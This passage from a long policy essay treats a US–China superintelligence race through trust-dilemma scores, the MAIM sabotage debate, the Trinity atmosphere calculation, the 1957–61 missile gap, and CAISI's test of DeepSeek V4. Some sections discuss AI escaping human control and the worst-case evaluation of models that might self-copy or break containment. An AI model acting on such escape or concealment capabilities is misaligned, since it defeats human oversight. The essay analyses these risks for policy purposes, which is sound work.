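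**Losing control.** The claim about severity is nearly true by definition. If a system could defeat the armed forces of every great power, the country that built it could not defend itself against it either. The claim about likelihood is less certain. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up or intervene, so Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would probably need a sudden leap, perhaps because AI systems had started improving AI. Methods for controlling one generation of systems might then fail on the next before anyone had time to develop new ones. This implies that the danger is greater if winning the race would give a decisive advantage than if it wouldn't. The danger could still be small, so a person who thinks alignment is easy can accept the comparison and still race.

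**Power at home.** The officials or executives who controlled an American superintelligence could ignore Congress and the courts, and they would have a much better chance of carrying out a coup. This undermines the promise, common among American supporters of a race, that beating China would protect democracy. The argument is strong if a few people could give the system any order they liked. Developers might instead build it to refuse illegal orders, or divide control among several institutions, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could work out such arrangements quickly and in secret. Someone who is sure that China will otherwise build superintelligence first might still favor a race, since a Chinese victory would concentrate power too.

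Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back if it expects the other to do so. They illustrate this with made-up scores in which each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

These scores show how much trust is necessary. Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back then gives the United States an average score of 10*p*, while racing gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine, or about 11 per cent, so with these scores inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

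The result depends heavily on the score for racing alone. If the United States valued that at 12 instead of 2, it would do better to race no matter what China did. The two countries would then be in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each has a reason to race even though both would be better off if neither did. Katzke and Futerman justify the low score by citing the dangers of war, lost control and tyranny, and by assuming that governments want security and not domination, though some governments want both. A president who thought the dangers small and American supremacy very valuable would not be in a trust dilemma.

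Even a government that cares only about survival could decide to race. In an example Katzke and Futerman give, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It thinks China is 20 per cent likely to build it otherwise, and it considers that just as bad as losing control, so it builds. If it had put the chance of a Chinese system at 5 per cent, it would have held back. An inflated estimate of China's progress could therefore lead a cautious government to race without any change in its values.

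### Would a rival attack?

The prediction of war is the most disputed part of the argument. Katzke and Futerman expect that a rival might prefer a limited attack on American data centres and chip factories, using cyberweapons or conventional missiles. They see three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. China might not have noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have no need to race. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for a project that large. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither country could slow down for safety without risking falling behind. China might also steal the system instead of attacking it, though better security against theft could make an attack more tempting.

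Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence of how real governments would act, because players in a game do not risk their own cities.

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, think sabotage is the more likely response. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a project aimed at an American monopoly would invite rivals to disable it, first by hacking and, if necessary, by striking data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each country would avoid an open bid for dominance because it would expect the others to sabotage it.

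Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that this would deter anyone. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare it with the conditions that make nuclear deterrence effective. The main differences are these:

| What deterrence needs | Nuclear attack | Bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A clear trigger | The launch of a weapon | Many small advances, with no obvious line between them |
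| Warning | Defenders can see missiles coming | Rivals may not find a project or understand how capable its systems are |
| A response that works | Surviving weapons can devastate the attacker | Developers may rebuild data centres or train elsewhere |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know what would follow | Governments have not accepted the rules |

Sabotage could also provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. If the United States expected this, it would not take China's threat of sabotage seriously.

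A reply posted under their article defends MAIM by proposing a clearer trigger: thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. That process would probably take months, so rivals would have time to notice and disrupt it. The proposal is an improvement, but automation has no obvious starting point. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI-driven improvement have arguably begun, because AI agents already do crucial work in AI engineering. A government would have to decide how automated the research must be before it attacked.

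Detecting the change would also be difficult. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet test on paper filters, but some senior American officials still refused at first to believe that their monopoly was over, according to the Modern War Institute's article. The article predicts that there will be no comparable way to detect the first superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the same objection to MAIM, which depends on each country being able to monitor the others' progress.

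Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They think stabilising measures could turn the urge to sabotage into a system of deterrence. They may be right about motives, but a superpower that wants to stop a rival may be unable to do so or unwilling to accept the consequences.

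Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether governments would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a visible surge in a rival's AI could cause similar alarm. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, adds in the Perry World House collection that Cold War leaders had years to develop ways of avoiding war, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

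The threat of sabotage therefore seems too uncertain to keep the peace, but it is still dangerous. If American leaders thought China was bluffing and Chinese leaders thought a small attack would go unpunished, both could be wrong. The sudden leap that would give the winner its advantage might also leave a rival too little time to recognise what was happening. A frightened government might then attack early, on poor evidence, or find out too late to act.

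### Three ways to lose a race

Rendall and colleagues make a case against racing that holds even if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence. They identify three risks: the United States could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or humans could lose control of AI altogether.

Rendall and colleagues do not think China is racing to superintelligence yet, but an American sprint might persuade it to start. The United States would then have created a competitor and might finish second. Finishing second would matter less if superintelligence brought no decisive advantage, but then the United States would have had little reason to race.

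War could follow from a mistaken fear. A Chinese leader who merely suspected that American AI could find every Chinese submarine might become more willing to fire in a crisis, or to hand more launch decisions to machines so that a first strike could not prevent retaliation. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating such decisions.

The danger of losing control is different because it crosses borders. If China lost control of a superintelligence, Americans would be in danger too. A rival's failed weapon is good news in an ordinary arms race, but here it might be the worst possible outcome, so each country has a selfish reason to help the other with safety. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of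 nuclear weapons.

A race makes it harder to act on this shared interest. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials could come to accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if they thought the alternative was defeat. A reader convinced that China is already sprinting will want to compare the dangers of racing with the dangers of stopping. Rendall and colleagues cannot put numbers on either, and the case against racing would be stronger with some estimate of both.

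### The calculation about the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project also faced a possible catastrophe that would have made victory worthless. Edward Teller worried that a fission bomb might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The heat from that fusion might ignite the surrounding air, and the reaction could spread around the planet. Teller took the question to Hans Bethe and other physicists, and Emil Konopinski worked through it in detail.

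In very hot air, fusing nuclei would add energy, while fast-moving electrons would lose it by giving off radiation. The physicists calculated both rates at different temperatures. If the losses were always greater than the gains, the reaction would die out, just as a damp log goes out if it loses heat faster than burning produces it.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, so the physicists assumed a reaction so strong that the real one would almost certainly be weaker. Even then, the energy lost always exceeded the energy released. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller reported this in 1946, the year after the first test. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's summary, in which energy losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions".

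The margin shrank as the temperature rose. At the smallest margin, energy losses were about 1.6 times the gains, which the report called disquieting. But this was at roughly 100 billion degrees, about a thousand times hotter than the inside of a fission bomb, and no bomb then under consideration could reach that temperature. The report also noted that electrons could lose additional energy to light, which would increase the margin.

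Most of the physicists seem to have been very confident that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. In a 1991 interview published in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Konopinski had shown this was "incredibly impossible". Shortly before the Trinity test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), General Groves was annoyed at first but later decided that the joking had calmed people's nerves.

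The written report was more careful. It concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a spreading reaction. However, its final lines, which the Nuclear Secrecy Blog reproduces, called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

Arthur Compton of the Chicago laboratory reportedly gave a more precise figure in an interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, published in 1959. By her account, he said he would have stopped the work if the chance of catastrophe had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculation came out slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, so he probably did say it. But Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number, and the 1946 report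 compares energy gains with losses without giving a probability. The figure is better evidence of how little risk Compton thought acceptable than of any calculated probability.

Physicists could assess whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere even though one important quantity was unknown, because they knew what air is made of, how strongly nuclei repel each other and how hot electrons radiate. They could also reduce the danger to one question, whether the reaction could ever produce more energy than it lost. They could still have been wrong if they had left out an important process. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as expected because its designers had overlooked a reaction in the lithium fuel. But the atmosphere calculation had a large safety margin at realistic temperatures, so a mistake of that size would not have changed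 the answer.

### Why nobody can do the same for AI

Researchers cannot do a similar calculation for a misaligned AI because they do not know the quantities it would require. They can count a system's parameters and measure the electricity it uses, but they cannot tell from either number what goals it has acquired. Rendall and colleagues explain that many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. No known law connects the amount of training to the chance that a system ends up with harmful goals.

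Experiments are a poor substitute for the kind of calculation the Trinity scientists could rely on before their test. Researchers learn a lot from testing today's systems, but the systems that matter most do not exist yet. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers could not test the later stages of rapid AI-driven improvement in advance. A test realistic enough to be conclusive would itself be dangerous.

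The available estimates rest on opinion rather than calculation. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Surveys like this can show that experts take a danger seriously, but the answers depend on judgement, and the respondents disagree widely. The 10 per cent in Katzke and Futerman's example is only an illustration.

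Ignorance does not prove that disaster is likely either. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, calls an AGI race "a suicide race" and says experts agree that there is no way to predict or control a system that could improve itself. Katzke and Futerman describe the experts as divided, which is more accurate. Nobody has shown whether a superintelligence would escape control.

Developers can borrow the wartime practice of assuming the worst about whatever they cannot measure. For AI, that means supposing that a system has harmful goals and asking whether it could do serious damage. If a model cannot copy itself, break through the security around it or carry out a long plan unnoticed, its goals matter much less. This works reasonably well for weak systems, but it cannot show that a superintelligence is safe, because a system able to overpower every rival army could also do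 great harm if its goals were wrong.

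## How US intelligence came to predict a missile gap

While a developer that wrongly assumes the worst about its own AI system loses some time and money, a government that assumes the worst about a rival may start a race. Between 1957 and 1961, American intelligence agencies repeatedly overestimated the Soviet missile force. In February 1960, they forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBM launchers by mid-1961, but it had only about four by then.

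The intelligence agencies estimated only Soviet strength, and they kept their estimates secret. Officials and senators still repeated the general message in public, and people compared it with the number of missiles the United States planned to build. Greg Thielmann, a former intelligence analyst, calls this an "apples and oranges" comparison in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The Soviet number was a guess at what Soviet industry could achieve, and comparing the most a rival could do with what one's own country intends to do will often show a gap.

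### The estimates

The agencies recorded their shared conclusions in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), to which any agency could add a dissent. The controversy began with a special estimate in December 1957. That August, the Soviet news agency TASS had publicised the first ICBM flight in *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957), and Soviet rockets had since put two satellites into orbit. In that estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), the agencies judged that the Soviet Union would probably have up to 10 prototype ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. According to a CIA briefing from the same week, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), they had previously expected this in 1960 or 1961.

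The agencies thought the Soviet Union could probably have 100 ICBMs about a year after the first 10, and 500 after "two or at most three years". On the two-year schedule, it would have 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

The agencies had "arbitrarily" defined a substantial capability as 500 missiles, according to a footnote, rather than deriving the number from evidence about Soviet plans. They then worked out how soon the Soviet Union could reach it. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's CIA collection *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, suggests that the number came from an earlier prediction by Air Force analysts of 500 long-range Soviet bombers. When the bombers failed to appear, he writes, the analysts applied the same number to missiles. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* traces the bomber false alarm to an air display in which the same planes apparently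 flew past twice.

These are the main estimates that followed:

| Date of estimate | Agreed figure | What the figure counts | Main dissents |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 | ICBMs possible by mid-1960 to mid-1961 | Joint Staff: ICBM flight tests had not yet begun |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Launchers expected in mid-1961 | Air Force: much faster growth after 1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | Launchers in mid-1961 | Army and Navy: "a few"; State Department: 75–125; Air Force: at least 120 |
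| September 1961 | 10–25 | Launchers at the time | Air Force: about 50 |
| October 1963 | 4 | First-generation launchers, in hindsight | |

In September 1961, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 ICBM launchers, in the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They thought they had good coverage of just over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and the top of the range allowed for launch sites they might have missed. Two years later, in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), they wrote that the Soviet Union had deployed its first-generation ICBM on only four launchers, all at one complex. People often misattribute this later figure to the September 1961 estimate.

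In September 1961, American leaders had good evidence that the Soviet Union did not have hundreds of ICBMs, but they could not have known that it had four.

### Too few tests

By August 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests, which cast doubt on the forecast of 500. Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force colonel, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was missing many more tests. Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the Atlas, the first American ICBM. Symington, a Democrat who hoped to become president, took Lanphier to see Allen Dulles, the CIA director.

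Lanphier had noticed a real inconsistency. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for service, so a country that had tested an ICBM only six times could hardly deploy 100 of them within a year or so. He inferred that there must have been more tests. An Air Force officer investigated for Dulles and found no sign of them. One plausible explanation was that Lanphier's sources had counted tests of shorter-range missiles. Over the following months, Dulles and his staff reluctantly concluded that the forecast was wrong, which also resolved the inconsistency.

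In August 1959 Dulles consulted a panel of missile experts. At their last meeting, in November 1958, they had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests by July, but there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace, but still thought that as many as 400 to 500 missiles could be ready by late 1962.

The agencies accepted the slower pace in their February 1960 estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, and wrote that the Soviet effort was "not a crash program". They now expected 350 to 450 launchers by mid-1963. The Air Force agreed with the forecast for 1961 but expected 640 launchers by mid-1963, because it believed the Soviet Union wanted decisive superiority rather than just enough missiles to deter an attack. The actual number in mid-1963 was 91, according to Bird and Bird's table of later findings.

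By August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a forecast. They issued a document with a chart of three possible Soviet programmes, which would produce 200, 400 or 700 ICBMs by mid-1963. The Army and Navy favoured the lowest figure, Dulles the middle one and the Air Force the highest. The document had 36 dissenting footnotes.

### How the analysts went wrong

In November 1968, Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who had worked on Soviet missiles during the controversy, reviewed the estimates for the agency's leaders. His paper appears in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Stoertz argued that the estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it. That conclusion was convenient for the CIA, but he was frank about the size of the error and identified four weaknesses in the reasoning behind it.

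**Analysts treated what the Soviet Union could do as a guide to what it would do.** The 1957 estimate described a possible force, but many people took it for a prediction. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, told Congress that earlier figures had dealt with "theoretical Soviet capability" and that the new estimate described what the Soviet Union would probably do. Many senators were suspicious. A year earlier, Gates's predecessor had told them that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States, and now officials were reporting a smaller danger because they were measuring it differently. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the Senate hearing, demanded to know why Dulles and his colleagues had made the change.

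The new method was better in principle, but the analysts had almost no direct evidence of Soviet intentions. They calculated how many missiles it would take to destroy American bomber bases and inferred that Soviet leaders would want a force of roughly that kind. They also noticed that the United States would soon protect its missiles in hardened sites, which would be much more difficult to destroy. To an American planner, this made 1961 the best time for the Soviet Union to have a large force. The analysts admitted in the CIA's June 1961 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, that they had used American criteria to decide which targets were worth attacking and how much damage would be enough.

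Soviet leaders appear to have chosen instead to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs and concentrate on a smaller successor. By September 1961, American analysts thought the Soviets had made this decision in about 1958. The first ICBM was reliable in flight but weighed around 450,000 to 500,000 pounds, about twice as much as an Atlas. It needed railway lines, permanent buildings and liquid fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. The Soviet Union was seriously expanding its missile forces, but few of the new missiles could reach the United States. It had built many medium-range missiles, and by September 1961 it had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for them, mostly aimed at Europe.

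**US intelligence did not take the lack of firm evidence of deployment to mean that there was none.** This reasoning, which Stoertz records, would be sound if nobody had looked in the right places, but American agencies searched hard. In 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations, many of them from an Air Force list that the other agencies had struggled to obtain. It confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam. An analyst who served on the group describes its work in the NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*. An earlier panel had reached the same conclusion that April, contradicting the official forecast of 35 launchers by the middle of the year.

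A failed search is stronger evidence when the search was likely to succeed. In June 1961 the agencies thought that 50 to 100 launchers would mean 10 to 15 separate complexes. Suppose there were 12, and analysts had a 30 per cent chance of finding each one. If the chances were independent, analysts would miss all 12 only about 1.4 per cent of the time (0.7¹²). The real chances were not independent, because the Soviet Union could use the same methods to hide every site. Still, each failed search should have made a large force look less likely.

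A large deployment would also have been hard to hide. Roland Inlow, who led much of the CIA's missile analysis, calculated that deploying 500 ICBMs would require hundreds of thousands of construction workers. His reasoning was similar to the inference that Germany could not have hidden a plant as large as Oak Ridge. In June 1961, Army and Navy intelligence argued that the Soviet missile was so bulky that American agencies would have noticed any substantial building programme. They therefore took the near absence of evidence for one as support for a low estimate.

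The Air Force drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. It attributed the lack of confirmed sites to Soviet secrecy and incomplete coverage. It wrote that even if some of its suspected locations proved to be mistakes, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them". It is hard to see what evidence could have changed the mind of an analyst who reasoned this way.

The analysts assumed a smooth build-up. The June 1961 estimate calculated that if a single large factory began production in early 1959 and reached a rate of 10 to 15 missiles a month by mid-1960, it would have made 200 to 300 by mid-1961. Subtracting those used for tests and space launches left 125 to 200 for the missile force. The arithmetic was reasonable, but the analysts had been unable to identify the factory. They could also learn little from successful test flights about how awkward the missile would be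 to deploy. The United States had too little experience with its own large missiles for them to know how far a real programme might depart from the calculation.

**Analysts supplied numbers because planners needed them.** Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimates, wrote in an unpublished note in February 1961 that American analysts had solid evidence about Soviet missile tests, but that their evidence about production and deployment was so poor that they "would prefer to pass over it completely". They felt that the threat was too serious for that, and that "we do not have the option whether or not to talk in numbers". Military planners needed numbers to decide how many missiles to order and how many bombers to keep ready.

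Supplying a number was not necessarily wrong. In June 1961 the State Department's intelligence chief argued that policymakers needed to know both the most likely size of the Soviet force and the largest possible size, which he put at 200 launchers. A president deciding how to protect bombers from surprise attack might well want both numbers, but people could repeat the larger one without the explanation. A wide range with an honest account of the evidence would have been more useful than a precise-looking forecast, but also easier for a politician to quote selectively.

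British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence as the Americans and estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately, though for most of the period they did relatively badly on medium-range missiles. Their success with ICBMs owed much to their different assumptions about the Soviet Union, which had a large effect on the estimates because the evidence was so poor. American analysts could have learned something by asking why the British expected a smaller ICBM force.

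### Khrushchev's bluff

The Soviet Union encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. He also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to the Arms Control Association, when his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power.

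American analysts had some reason to believe Khrushchev. The agencies had observed in 1957 that Soviet claims of this kind were usually based on real achievements, and Sputnik had just confirmed one of them. In June 1959, CIA analysts studying Soviet statements accepted his claim about mass production as fact. Khrushchev gained some of the influence of a large missile force without paying for one, but he also gave Americans a reason to build a large force of their own.

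### The Gaither Report and the rivalry between the services

Eisenhower had asked the Gaither panel for a second opinion on early warning and the protection of civilians. Its report was secret, but newspapers soon discussed it. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, shared the panel's fear that American bombers were vulnerable to attack, and explained why in a classified study and then in a widely read article of January 1959. He argued that deterrence depended on the forces the United States would have left after an attack, rather than on how the two sides' missile totals compared.

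This argument depended on a fairly large Soviet force, though not on a missile gap in the ordinary sense. In June 1961 the agencies calculated that about 50 Soviet launchers could threaten the 25 largest American urban areas, and that about 100 would give the Soviets a moderate chance of severely damaging the bomber bases. Four launchers could threaten a few cities but not the bomber force.

RAND's strategists had no good way to discover the problem, because after 1958 the CIA stopped giving its estimates to contractors and RAND depended on the Air Force's figures. According to Kaplan, RAND's analysts tested their conclusions against attacks by only 150 or 250 missiles and thought this was generous to the Soviet Union. Few of them knew that Army and Navy intelligence expected far fewer. The restriction protected secrets, but it also kept some of the country's most influential strategists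 from hearing a serious objection to their assumptions.

The Air Force had a clear interest in high estimates. More Soviet missiles meant more targets for American bombers and missiles and more American losses to allow for in an attack, which were both reasons to enlarge the Air Force. Intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, went beyond even the Air Force's official figures. General George Keegan gave briefings on Soviet ICBMs supposedly hidden in barns and medieval monasteries.

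The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so low estimates of the Soviet ICBM force suited them. Many people in the CIA and the Air Force dismissed their figures partly for this reason and partly because the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. But the Army and Navy estimates were the closest to the truth. An agency's interests are a good reason to check its argument, but they do not show that its conclusion is wrong. In June 1961 the Army and Navy gave specific reasons that others could have judged on their merits, such as the size of the missile and the failure to find a single site.

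### What Kennedy had been told

Eisenhower did not believe in the gap. He had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the Soviet bombers that analysts had predicted, and had learned that many of the forecast's assumptions were false. He also knew about the U-2, a secret spy plane that had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956. In August 1958 he told Symington that the senator's Air Force sources could not know everything that senior officials knew, but he did not mention the U-2.

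The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop promoted the idea of a missile gap, and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. That October, Kennedy said on television that the Soviets "are going to be ahead of us in those very decisive weapons" in the early 1960s.

Day's *Of myths and missiles* uses a letter from Dulles to Eisenhower to show that it is too simple to say, as one popular story does, that Kennedy did not know the truth about the missile gap until he took office. On 23 July 1960, Dulles briefed Kennedy for about two hours on several subjects, including Soviet missiles and bombers. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles replied that this was a question for the Defense Department.

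The letter does not record which numbers Dulles gave. The latest agreed estimate was still February's, which projected 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961. Symington had written to Eisenhower in 1958 that the United States was due to have 65 Atlas missiles by 1961. If Kennedy compared those figures, he would have found a gap without using the Air Force's higher forecasts. The NSA analyst who reviewed the suspected sites thought Kennedy had merely reflected the estimates of the time.

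That defence is mostly fair, but Kennedy also presented an uncertain forecast as settled. Thielmann adds that Kennedy preferred the Air Force's numbers to what Eisenhower's officials told him. He had an obvious political reason to prefer them, but it is hard to know whether he also found them convincing. Dulles's answer left him without an official comparison of the two forces, which voters would have wanted.

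### How satellites closed the gap

U-2 flights could have settled the missile gap argument sooner if they had covered more of the Soviet Union. The flights risked a confrontation, and Eisenhower stopped them for 16 months at the height of the controversy. He allowed them again partly because of pressure to find Soviet missiles. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 piloted by Francis Gary Powers. One of his targets was Plesetsk, in the north, where analysts suspected an ICBM base. The United States then ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union.

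A satellite programme called Corona replaced them. After more than a dozen attempts, the programme recovered its first film in August 1960. That film provided more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, though in less detail. In December another satellite photographed an ICBM site. The first pictures did not end the dispute, because analysts had to rule out large forces everywhere the missiles might be. This took repeated flights, and clouds or poor film could leave gaps in the coverage.

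Other sources helped analysts interpret the photographs. In October 1960 a rocket exploded at Tyuratam and killed many people, including the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Moscow Radio reported he had died in an air crash. American analysts gradually worked out that the rocket was a new type of ICBM, which weakened the assumption that the Soviet Union would deploy large numbers of its older ICBM.

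In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev's supposedly huge ICBM force hardly existed, although he expected the Soviet Union to build one eventually. A single spy could have been wrong or planted, but his account became much more convincing when satellite images showed that suspected ICBM sites were either something else or still under construction.

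In June the agencies were still unsure whether they were failing to find missiles because of Soviet secrecy or because there were few to find. Analysts then identified two ICBM complexes in photographs from June and July, which gave them a better idea of what such sites looked like. An expert panel concluded in early September that no more than 25 launch pads were operational. On 21 September the agencies issued their sharply reduced estimate. Four days later Alsop, who had done much to promote the gap, published the estimate's main finding in his column, writing that the estimated maximum number of Soviet ICBMs had fallen from about 200 to "well under 50".

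The Air Force still dissented, estimating about 50 launchers at that time and 250 by mid-1963. The other agencies forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, and the later count of 91 fell within their range. They had improved their forecast within a few months because they now had a reliable starting point and could see how long a site took to build.

### Why the American build-up continued

The missile gap did not cause the American ICBM programme, which Eisenhower had given the highest national priority in 1955. The Navy began work on Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, in 1956. The first Atlas entered service in September 1959, less than two years after the estimate that began the controversy. Belfield guesses that an American sprint advanced ICBMs by around five years, but the gap claim alone could not account for such a sprint, because much of the urgency came earlier.

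Sputnik and the fears that followed added to the effort. Bird and Bird write that the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. In 1958 the Air Force began developing Minuteman, a smaller ICBM that it could keep ready to fire in underground silos. It also dispersed its bombers among more bases and kept some in the air. According to Kaplan, commanders accepted dispersal and airborne patrols partly because both would require more planes. He writes that they resisted expensive underground shelters for bombers, which might have made the other two measures less necessary. The effects of the gap claim are hard to separate from those of Sputnik because the same people used both to argue for more weapons.

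In February 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, told reporters that there was no missile gap. The next month Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and more capacity to make Minuteman missiles. He was planning under considerable uncertainty, because the June and September estimates had not yet appeared. But the build-up continued after the September estimate, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

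The United States still had several reasons to continue its missile buildup. Missiles in silos and submarines were more likely than bombers on runways to survive an attack, which was valuable even if the Soviet Union was behind. The intelligence agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers. They thought the Soviet Union could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963, and its force did eventually grow faster than they expected. These reasons supported building a secure American force, but they did not establish that it needed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

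Military and political interests probably also affected the size of the force. The Air Force had wanted several thousand ICBMs, and manufacturers had contracts to protect. Kennedy had campaigned on the claim that Eisenhower had let the country fall behind, so a large cut would have been embarrassing. As at Los Alamos, people who had started the work out of fear of a rival now had other reasons to continue.

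We cannot know how many missiles the United States would have built if its analysts had been right in 1957. It would almost certainly have built ICBMs, and would have had good reason to protect them from attack. The gap claim probably made the programme larger and more hurried. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, two CIA analysts whose history appears in the same collection, write that the controversy also led directly to Powers's flight. Khrushchev used the incident to break up a summit with Eisenhower in Paris later that month.

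## Whether fear of China's AI is a new missile gap

In October 2026, weeks after leading American AI companies pledged to slow down, Ben Vagle wrote that people who expected China to win as a result were repeating the missile gap. He disputed their view of what China can do. The journalist Garrison Lovely had made the comparison two years earlier, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, but he disputed a belief about what China wants. On the day the USCC called for its Manhattan Project-like programme, Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely looked for evidence of this in the commission's 793-page report and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending an American race. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, has also drawn the missile-gap comparison.

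Vagle could be right and Lovely wrong, or the reverse. China might have excellent models and a government that mainly wants them in factories and hospitals, or mediocre models and a secret order to build superintelligence no matter what it takes. Its chips, money and electricity would also limit what a crash effort could achieve if Beijing ordered one.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Few people had heard of DeepSeek before January 2025, when the success of its R1 model wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). Gul thinks DeepSeek is now only one of dozens of strong Chinese developers.

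The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published the most detailed test of a Chinese model. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of problems in hacking, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. CAISI found that the model was the best Chinese one it had tested, and about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026).

To estimate the gap in months, CAISI assigned each model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a problem is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

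According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 was level with American models that were only about two months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of problems. In three mathematics competitions, V4 scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison. But it scored only 44 per cent, against GPT-5.5's 78 per cent, on a private CAISI test of converting software between programming languages, and 46 per cent against 79 per cent on partly private abstract puzzles. Developers can tune a model to public tests, sometimes by accident, so the private ones are probably a better guide. However, outsiders cannot inspect all of CAISI's problems, and CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the contest, although it did choose its tests before it saw the results.

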